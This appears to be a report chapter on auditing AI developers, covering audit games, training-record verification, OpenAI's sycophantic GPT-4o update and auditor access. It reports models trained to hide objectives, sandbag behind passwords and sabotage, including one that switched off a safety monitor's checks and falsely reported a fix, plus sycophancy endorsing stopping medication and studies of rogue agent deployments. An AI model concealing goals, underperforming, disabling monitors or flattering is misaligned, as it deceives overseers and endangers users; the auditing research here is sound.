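To test how much auditors can discover, researchers have secretly trained a model to misbehave and asked other people to investigate it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, in which researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training.

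The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models. According to one, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to behave in ways these imaginary reward models would score highly, and to conceal this objective when asked about it. The model also exploited some flaws that were described in the documents but not included in this later training.

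Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

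This supports the case for letting auditors see training records, but four teams are too few to measure how much difference each kind of access made. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. A developer that accidentally rewards the wrong thing probably won't have such documents.

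Anthropic later repeated the game with AI agents in place of human teams. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Individual agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were again key to success. The researchers had partly developed the agents on the same game, so success rates may be lower in other cases.

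### What later audit games found

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A developer could train a dangerous model to underperform in the same way so that it passed a safety test, so the game partly tested whether auditors could catch a dishonest company.

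With 160 hours of work, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly classified all three honest ones as sandbagging. They then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and got two of the five right, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that anyone had hidden anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with passwords may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. In a real company, the training data would probably have exposed the scheme much faster, since it would include deliberately weak answers to questions that lacked the password.

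*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection of 56 models, built to compare auditing tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests or scepticism about laws regulating AI. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers also trained the models not to confess to it.

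An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58% with the best tool, in which a second AI wrote varied openings of texts for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals generally did worse, although some helped with particular behaviours.

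The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model it was auditing. Across all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Nobody outside a company knows which group its models resemble, so an auditor can't assume that a benchmark's success rate will hold in a real audit. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might have done better.

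Some training histories left clues. One of the models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When the agent had this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. These users resembled the ones in its training data and helped the agent identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts in one group of models. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it. Deliberately implanted behaviours like this may leave clearer traces than flaws that emerge gradually during a long training run.

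Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but didn't train them to conceal it. One of them, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, switched off the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed. A colleague might have taken this for terrible programming, but it was one of several such cases. Bowman correctly sorted the three saboteurs from two harmless models within two hours, using about 2,100 conversations that an AI auditor had generated.

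Working alone, the AI auditor caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the other two models' sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

In all these games, the auditors could answer correctly by finding out what a model does, without reconstructing how it had learned to do it. Bowman could identify a saboteur without knowing that its training data included invented stories about misconduct at Anthropic. An auditor judging the developer would need to know how the model was trained, since the same behaviour could come from an employee's malice, a supplier's contaminated data or a badly designed reward.

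### Checking a record of the training

An auditor can check a record that the developer made during training instead of inferring the history from the finished model. Most such schemes use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give an auditor the hash of a secret file today and show later that the file hasn't changed.

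A typical check works as follows:

1. The developer divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. It also records the data in the order used, the code, the settings and any random numbers.

2. As training proceeds, the developer sends the auditor hashes of all these files. It now can't quietly replace one of them.

3. After training, the auditor chooses some segments at random. The developer mustn't be able to predict the choice.

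4. For each chosen segment, the developer provides the checkpoints at both ends, the data and the code. The auditor confirms that they match the hashes.

5. The auditor starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

6. The auditor also confirms that the final checkpoint matches the model that the developer tested and released.

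Because of rounding, the comparison in step 5 needs a tolerance. If W₀ is the earlier checkpoint, W₁ the later one and W′ the auditor's own result, the auditor could calculate

r = ‖W′ − W₁‖ / ‖W₁ − W₀‖

which is the size of the discrepancy relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. An r of 0.001 might be rounding error, while an r of 0.5 means that something other than the recorded training probably happened. Honest repetitions on similar machines can help the auditor to decide where to draw the line.

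How many segments should the auditor check? If the run has N segments, the records of k of them are false and the auditor checks n at random, the chance of missing every false one is

P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)ᵏ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 segments are false. If the auditor checks 50, the chance of missing all ten is about 60%, so the auditor finds at least one about 40% of the time. To find one 95% of the time, the auditor has to check about 260.

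Those 260 segments make up 26% of the training, so checking them requires about 26% of the original computing power. If the run cost 100 million dollars, checking 260 segments would cost roughly 26 million and checking 50 would cost 5 million. A 40% chance of detection may still deter a company if the penalty for a false record is severe enough.

Sampling is a poor way to find small changes. If one segment in 1,000 is false, an auditor who checks 50 has a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. Even a very small share of the training data can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), which also describes the auditing of training data as "significantly underdeveloped".

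### From proof-of-learning to exact repetition

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a scheme of this type in *Proof-of-Learning*, mainly to help a developer show that it had trained a model itself and not stolen it. Their verifier repeats the steps in which the weights changed most, rather than randomly chosen segments, on the theory that a forger would need some suspiciously large jumps. The verifier has to tolerate small differences caused by rounding, which leaves some room for forgery. Later researchers, including several of the original team, showed that a dishonest trainer could sometimes produce a record that passed the check without doing the training it described.

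In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address a question an auditor is more likely to ask, which is what data produced a model's weights. They call a protocol that answers this a proof-of-training-data. One of their methods uses the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. At each checkpoint, the auditor can test whether the model does unusually well on the data that the developer says it had just used. If it doesn't, the developer may have trained on something else.

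This test takes much less computation than repeating the training, because the auditor only has to run the model on samples of text. An auditor could test every checkpoint and repeat the training only for the suspicious ones. In experiments, the researchers' methods together caught all the attacks then known from work on proof-of-learning. But the researchers acknowledge that a developer could still add a small amount of undisclosed data without being caught.

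In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh tried to remove the need for a tolerance. The developer does each calculation with extra precision and then rounds the result. This removes most small differences between chips, but not when a number falls almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. If the machines were rounding to whole numbers, for example, one chip might get 2.4999 and round down, while another got 2.5001 and rounded up. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in these borderline cases, and the auditor's machine rounds the same way.

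With this method, they reproduced training exactly on three different types of Nvidia chip. If an auditor's result differs at all, the two sides can compare hashes to find the step where their training runs diverged. The largest model they tested was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from the same year as the paper, has about 3,500 times as many. A developer also has to adopt the method before training starts, so it can't help with models that already exist.

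Storing checkpoints is also a problem at that scale. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would need about 810 terabytes. To restart training properly, the auditor also needs the optimiser's state, a set of running averages that can be even larger than the weights. Reinforcement learning would be even harder to repeat, because the model generates much of its own training material, sometimes with tools whose results change from day to day.

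### Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

All the methods above require the developer to show someone its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It is mathematical evidence that a computation was done correctly, and a checker can verify it without seeing the private data or weights used. A developer could use one to prove that a certain training procedure, applied to data with a certain hash, produced its model.

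The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters took about 15 minutes, using batches of 16 images. At that rate, the proof for a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Verification took only about 130 milliseconds. Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many parameters as that model, so producing these proofs would need to take vastly less computation before a developer could use them on a whole run of that size.

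Trusted hardware is much closer to being practical. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and then sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which program ran. If the program also hashes its inputs and outputs, the statement can link a dataset to the model trained on it. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that the protected mode usually slowed language models by less than 7% when they answered queries. The slowdown could be larger in training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

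With this approach, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. Researchers with physical access to protected machines have repeatedly found ways to defeat the protection. This is a particular problem in audits because the developer, or a company it pays, usually keeps the machines in its own building. Inspections and tamper-evident seals could make an attack harder, but they would also make the audit slower and more intrusive.

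These methods cover only the training that the developer declares. A company could present a flawless record of one run and omit a further round of training on another cluster. An auditor could detect that omission by checking the final hash against the released model, because the two wouldn't match. But the auditor couldn't use hashes to find 19 abandoned versions, and would have to go back to chip logs and invoices to look for them.

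### Valid proofs of bad training

Even a perfect proof establishes only that a certain computation took place. If a developer trained on pirated books, it could hash them like any other files, and the proof would still be valid. Whether the developer had a right to use the books depends on how it obtained them, which isn't part of the computation.

A proof doesn't show that the training was sensible either. Google's accidental penalty would have passed every check described here. An auditor who repeated the run would have applied the same penalty to the same reasoning and ended up with the same weights, within the tolerance.

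The proof would have given the auditor confidence that the reward code in the files was the code Google used. Someone would still have had to read that code, notice that the penalty reached the written reasoning, and understand why this was a problem. The people who set up the run presumably knew the code better than any auditor would, and they had let the mistake through.

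## How people, data and training combine

An auditor could examine a developer's staff, data and training records separately, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still miss a breach. An example is the medical questions that volunteers gave for academic research and a developer used to train a commercial chatbot. A model can also behave badly because of how people, data and training combine, even when each looks fine separately. That is harder to spot because there may be no consent form to check the behaviour against.

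### Emergence and abstraction errors

Mökander and colleagues use "emergence" to mean that a whole can have properties that its parts don't have individually. For example, two medicines can each be safe alone but dangerous together, and testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the danger. Safety engineers have long known about this problem. Mökander, citing the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, notes that most accidents in engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than failed components.

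Computer scientists often describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out everything around it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this leads to an "abstraction error", in which fairness is treated as a property of software when it belongs to the court or employer that uses the software.

Their main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Suppose it recommends detaining 30% of defendants in group A and 30% in group B. Judges follow all of these recommendations and also detain 10% of the remaining defendants in group A and 20% in group B. In total, the court detains 37% of group A and 44% of group B. An auditor could truthfully report that the software recommends detention equally often for both groups, even though the court detains a larger share of group B.

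Brundage and colleagues apply the term to audits of AI companies. They describe four ways in which an auditor can be right about one part and wrong about the company:

- The auditor examines the company's best-controlled product and overlooks a riskier one, such as an internal research model with wider permissions.
- The company changes the settings around a model after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool.
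- Each component is safe alone, but the assembled system isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them when a developer builds it into an agent that works through many small steps.
- The public product is secure, but the company stores the model's weights carelessly, so a thief can take the weights and run them without any of the product's safeguards.

The error can also be unfair to a developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep the risk low even if the model has worrying tendencies.

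Many tests of chatbots risk a similar error. Researchers often send their questions through an API, a connection meant for programmers, because it is cheaper and gives them more control. The public mostly uses an app that remembers earlier conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) argues that tests through the API can't show how chatbots behave with people at scale because of this difference. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' finding that the same prompt can get different answers through the API and in real users' sessions, because the apps personalise their replies.

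### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users to please them. It endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

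OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that engineers often test many small adjustments independently, then combine them into one model and evaluate that. The GPT‑4o update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

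One change rewarded the model for answers users rated thumbs-up and penalised it for those they rated thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training scores each answer by

S = (1 − w)P + wU

where P is the score from the main reward signal, U measures how much users like the answer, and w is the weight on users' approval. An honest answer has P = 0.8 and U = 0.4, and a flattering one has P = 0.6 and U = 0.9. If one change sets w to 0.2, the honest answer still wins by 0.72 to 0.66. Another change that adds 0.2 would pass the same test on its own. With both changes, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

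OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that these users were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers'.

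The table shows what an auditor would probably have found at each point by looking at only one part of the process.

| Event | People alone | Data alone | Training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users rate answers | People sincerely rating what they liked | Genuine ratings | Nothing yet |
| Engineers add the ratings to the reward | Competent staff making a reasonable change | The same genuine ratings | A new reward signal that is often useful |
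| Staff test the combined model | Staff following the usual procedure | Test questions that don't measure flattery | Good scores |
| Expert testers feel uneasy | A vague concern about tone | Nothing | Nothing |
| Managers approve the release | A judgement call, backed by good results | Nothing | The released model is the one that staff tested |

The auditor who examined people would have come closest, but would have had little reason to side with the testers. Someone who also knew about the reward could have noticed that the A/B test was a poor check on it, because both measured what users liked in the short term. A model that learned to flatter would do well on both. The expert testers' doubts were valuable partly because they didn't depend on users' approval.

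This is easier to see in hindsight. A direct test for sycophancy might have caught the problem without any of this reasoning, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But OpenAI would have had to realise it needed the test.

The combination may not have been to blame, either. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Engineers could separate the effects of three changes by training eight versions of the model, one for each way of including or omitting them. OpenAI doesn't report such an experiment in either of its accounts.

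### Whether OpenAI broke a rule

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic". The model clearly failed to follow it, but it is less clear whether the company broke a promise, because the Model Spec sets out OpenAI's aims and training doesn't always achieve them. Georgetown Law also points to the company's public commitments to "rigorous measurement" and "proactive risk mitigation", but these are too vague to show whether OpenAI broke them.

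OpenAI seems to have followed its own release procedure. At the time, the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so managers were free to release a model that testers found slightly off. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even on the basis of testers' judgements and even when A/B tests look good. Releasing the same model a month later would probably have broken that commitment, though OpenAI didn't specify how serious a tester's concern has to be to block a release.

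An auditor would also want to know what the staff understood before the release. OpenAI said its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. An auditor could use the channel's dates and messages to check whether the testers' concern was as vague as OpenAI suggested.

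### Fifteen parts and 120 combinations

Suppose a developer has five policies for rating answers, six data mixtures and four training recipes. These 15 parts can form 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 combinations. An auditor who started from the developer's usual combination and changed one part at a time would examine 13 of them. The auditor would miss any problem that arises only when two parts change at once, because it would be among the other 107.

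The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten possible system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation), there would be 1,200 combinations. If the developer were instead choosing which of ten small adjustments to include in an update, it would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible updates.

Software testers sometimes test only enough combinations to cover every pair of choices. In the example with 120 combinations, 30 carefully chosen ones would include every pair. But if a problem required one particular rating policy, one data mixture and one recipe together, the 30 would have only a one in four chance of including it. Each combination also requires training a separate model, so few auditors could afford even 30.

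The developer releases one model rather than 120, so an auditor can test that model and then examine how the developer controls changes, tests combinations and responds to warnings.

The auditor needs a reliable history to check changes to a model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes a tamper-evident record that links technical events, such as training runs and tests, to the approvals and waivers people gave. The auditor could compare two successive releases and check that the record lists every difference between them, with a name beside each.

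To audit how people, data and training combine, the auditor should check that staff tested the final model after the last change, and that the tests could have detected the likely harm. OpenAI would have met only the first requirement. When engineers reward a model for pleasing users, for example, at least one test should measure something other than whether it pleases them.

To check how a company handles warnings, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors review release checklists, records of decisions and logs of concerns that staff passed up to managers, and interview staff about how the company makes decisions in practice. Overriding a warning isn't always a mistake. If testers have doubts about almost every model, a company that always deferred to them would release almost nothing. But an auditor can look at how often managers overrode the testers and how often the testers turned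 out to be right. If managers have never delayed a release because of a tester's concern, the testers probably have little influence.

This reply mostly works, but good controls only make a harmful combination less likely. The auditor can therefore say that the developer managed its changes properly, but not that the result is harmless.

### Layered audits and audits of users

Mökander and colleagues propose auditing in three layers. The model auditor describes the model's limitations, and application auditors check whether products built on the model take those limitations into account. Logs from those products then help the developer redesign the model. The governance auditor checks that the developer has a procedure for learning from the logs.

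A model auditor might have warned that GPT-4o tended to flatter, and a governance auditor could have asked why nobody tested for this before each release. But the proposal places the model audit after initial training and before the developer adapts the model for particular products. The sycophantic update came almost a year after GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT, so a new model audit wouldn't have been due. The proposal relies on continuous application audits to catch later changes, and those auditors would have had only a few days to catch this one. The three audits require different skills, so different organisations may carry them out, and somebody still has to read all three reports together.

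*Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) proposes examining a system and its users together. The auditor sends the system inputs and records its outputs, but also varies what users see and records how they respond.

They tried this on targeted advertising with 244 paid volunteers, who installed a browser extension. For a week, the extension recorded the advertisements each volunteer saw. It then paired the volunteers at random and, for another week, showed each one the advertisements meant for their partner. Volunteers responded better to their own advertisements on every measure, including interest and later recognition. But they responded better to their partner's advertisements after a week of seeing them than they had before. Some of the apparent benefit of targeting may therefore come from familiarity, which an audit of the algorithm alone couldn't have revealed.

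*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) used the same method to compare X's algorithmic timeline with a chronological one. An auditor could give two groups of volunteers different versions of a chatbot, one more flattering than the other, and see whether the group with the more flattering version comes to rely on it or checks its advice less often. This would track the changes over time that OpenAI said it had neglected.

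Lam and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting users is costly, that two weeks is short, and that their system worked only on desktop computers. It would also be unethical to give a chatbot that encourages delusions to people who are prone to them. The method covers users but not raters, data suppliers or engineers, so it could show that an update harms people without showing what the developer did to cause it.

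### Safety cases and tracing incidents

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and supports each with evidence. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use similar methods.

For the GPT-4o update, the main claim might have been that the new model was no more likely than the old one to give harmful advice. To support it, OpenAI would have needed to argue that the model didn't endorse users' bad decisions and that somebody had resolved the testers' concerns. OpenAI had good general test results but no evidence for either supporting claim. Writing the claims down might have revealed the missing evidence before the release.

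A safety case covers only the dangers its author thinks of, and the author usually works for the developer. If nobody at OpenAI had included flattery, the argument could have looked complete. An auditor therefore has to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence. Brundage and colleagues call for research into a safety case for a whole organisation, which would combine evidence about its models, computing hardware and management.

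An auditor can also start from a known harm and work backwards:

1. Find out which version of the model, with which instructions and settings, produced the harmful answer.

2. List everything that changed since the last version that didn't give such answers.

3. For each change, find out who proposed it, what they expected and how they tested it.

4. Look for warnings, and find out who knew about them and decided to continue.

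5. Retrain the model without the suspected changes, separately and together, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

6. Compare what people did with the rules that applied on that day.

OpenAI's longer account covers much of steps 2 to 4 but doesn't identify who approved the release, which is one of Georgetown Law's questions. In July 2025, Georgetown Law also noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

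What an audit finds depends on where it starts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. An auditor who compared the April version only with the March one could have explained why the problem got worse but not how it began. Altman had received unusual emails from users in March, so an auditor who started with those would have looked further back.

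Tracing works only after somebody notices a problem. The April model's flattery was so extreme that users complained immediately, and a subtler version might have lasted much longer. A trace also covers only one failure, so it can't show that the developer's other releases were sound.

### Where the audit should stop

An audit that includes people, data, training and users has no obvious boundary. Users affect the model through their ratings, and the model affects users, their families and perhaps their doctors. A developer can reasonably complain that it can't prepare for an audit that might examine anything. An auditor who can always ask for one more record may never reach a finding.

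*Making Algorithms Public* (2024) discusses four attempts to audit algorithmic systems. Their success varied with how the auditors defined the system and what counted as success. The paper calls the choice of scope "contestable, negotiable, and political".

It is best to let the claim determine the scope of the audit. For any fact, the auditor can ask whether the claim could be false if that fact were different. To check that raters earn at least 15 dollars an hour, an auditor needs payrolls and waiting times but not the reward code. To check that a developer tests every update for sycophancy before release, the auditor needs the list of updates and the dated test results but not the payrolls. A claim that an update doesn't harm vulnerable users is much broader and would require a much larger investigation, although a developer that finds this too intrusive can make a narrower claim.

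Nonnecke (2024) similarly notes in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming* that NIST has identified more than 50 types of bias, and that reducing one can cause others to emerge. She therefore wants auditors to specify which types they evaluated and whether fixing those made others appear. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover only risks that can be directly linked to a company's action or inaction, which excludes, for example, the gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI.

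Limiting an audit to specific claims makes it finite, but somebody has to choose the claims. If the developer chooses them, it can pick claims that each cover a single department, and the auditor may confirm them all without looking at how the departments' work fits together. The auditor or a regulator should therefore be able to add at least one claim about the finished product, such as that someone with the power to delay its release had read the concerns raised by every team that worked on it.

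## What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor can't check whether a manager read every team's concerns before a release without seeing those concerns, and the developer usually decides whether the auditor sees them. For most of the short history of AI auditing, companies have shown outsiders very little besides the finished model, though a few began to show more in 2026.

### Three kinds of access

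Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish three main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the system's inner workings, including its weights, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material around the system, such as code, documents, training data and the results of internal tests. An auditor examining the developer's conduct would also interview staff.

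Some kinds of access fall between the first two. For example, a developer may reveal the probability the model gave to each word. Most tests of whether a particular text was in the training data require these probabilities.

| Can the auditor tell... | Black-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the system refuses to help make weapons? | For the requests the auditor thinks of | More reliably, using stronger attacks | Internal test results show where to look |
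| whether the model lacks the knowledge or just refuses to share it? | Rarely | Often, by training it further | Records may show what the developer filtered out |
| whether staff knew of a flaw before release? | No | No | If someone wrote it down or will talk |
| whether the developer bought its books? | No | No | From receipts and download records |
| whether raters earned what the developer promised? | No | No | If the records include suppliers' payrolls |

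White-box access gives an auditor all of a model's weights, but not information about the company, such as its payroll. For questions about the developer's conduct, outside-the-box access, which includes the developer's records, matters most. Access to the model can still help the auditor check those records, for instance by repeating a safety test that the developer says the model passed.

Casper and colleagues describe several weaknesses of black-box tests, even as tests of the model. The auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

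The term "outside-the-box access" is also broad, since a developer might provide anything from a two-page summary of the model to its complete training records. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to state what access they had and what methods they used, because a reader can't interpret the result otherwise.

### The case for starting with black-box access

Cen and Alur would guarantee auditors black-box access and add more only where the audit's question requires it. A document may describe an older version of the system or a plan that nobody carried out, a problem that doesn't arise with the model's own answers. Black-box testing also doesn't require the developer to reveal its secrets or anyone's personal data. Auditors can use the same test on different models, keep using it when a developer changes its training methods, and afford to repeat it often.

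One proposal is for auditors to decide how much further access they need by treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts by presuming, for example, that the developer complied, and asks how surprising the evidence would be if that were true. The auditor also chooses an acceptable rate of false accusations, and can then work out what evidence the test requires.

This approach shows quite precisely where black-box access fails. If a breach has no effect on the model's outputs, the auditor's evidence looks the same whether or not the breach happened, so

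P(flag | breach) = P(flag | compliance)

Some breaches don't change how a model responds to queries. Underpaying raters will often be one of them. An auditor who can only query the model, and who accepts a 5% risk of falsely accusing a compliant developer, will catch only 5% of these breaches, however many queries they send.

The choice of presumption also affects how developers behave. If the auditor has to prove a breach, a developer with something to hide gains by withholding records, whereas withholding them counts against a developer that has to prove compliance.

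Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process, since an audit that many companies must undergo can't be tailored to each one. This seems right for an audit of, say, whether hiring software is fair. Google made a related argument to the European Union in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Even if it is true of performance, it doesn't apply to how a company got its data.

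### Why developers withhold evidence

Developers have five main reasons for refusing an auditor's request, and most of them are legitimate at least some of the time.

The most obvious reason for a company to limit what an auditor sees is to protect trade secrets. A rival could learn a lot from a company's training methods or from how it divides its computing power among them. Some laws explicitly accept this reason. California's privacy law, for example, requires some businesses to submit risk assessments but lets them leave out trade secrets.

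A related worry is that confidential information could be stolen or leaked from the auditor. METR's *Updates* describe two incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

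Training files, users' conversations and payrolls also contain personal data. EU regulators may handle such data only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Even in an audit of its compliance with privacy law, a company that gave the auditor every user's conversations might break that law.

A fourth reason is legal privilege. In the United States, a company can generally keep its lawyers' confidential advice out of court, but it usually loses that protection if it shows the advice to an outsider. A developer that gave an auditor its lawyers' memo about pirated books might have to give the same memo to the authors suing it. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, though, so the auditor can still ask for the download logs.

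Finally, access takes up staff time, because someone has to find the records, explain them and set up the accounts. An auditor who asks for everything may draw engineers away from making the model safe.

An auditor can ask a developer which of these reasons applies to each refusal, because the remedies differ. If a record contains personal data, the developer can often remove the names. If the auditor wants to know whether a safety test happened before a release, the developer can black out the test questions and leave the date. A developer that can't give a reason for withholding a record, or suggest a narrower version of it, probably has another motive.

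### METR's pilot with four developers

METR tried out a common procedure with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very robust against the companies' defences.

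METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish the report, although it had sometimes accepted that condition before. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the release of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

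Each company could also redact or anonymise private information about itself. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It connects some of these choices with its need for good working relationships.

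METR says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. An audit of conduct would need stricter terms, because an omitted detail too small to change an estimate of the danger from rogue agents could still show that a company broke a promise, even a minor one.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers, and interviews with key employees. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider in this position needs to know what to ask, because no one is required to volunteer the relevant documents.

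An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, has a better chance of coming across it. In March 2026, METR published the results of a small trial in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with similar results.

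In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and Anthropic committed itself to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

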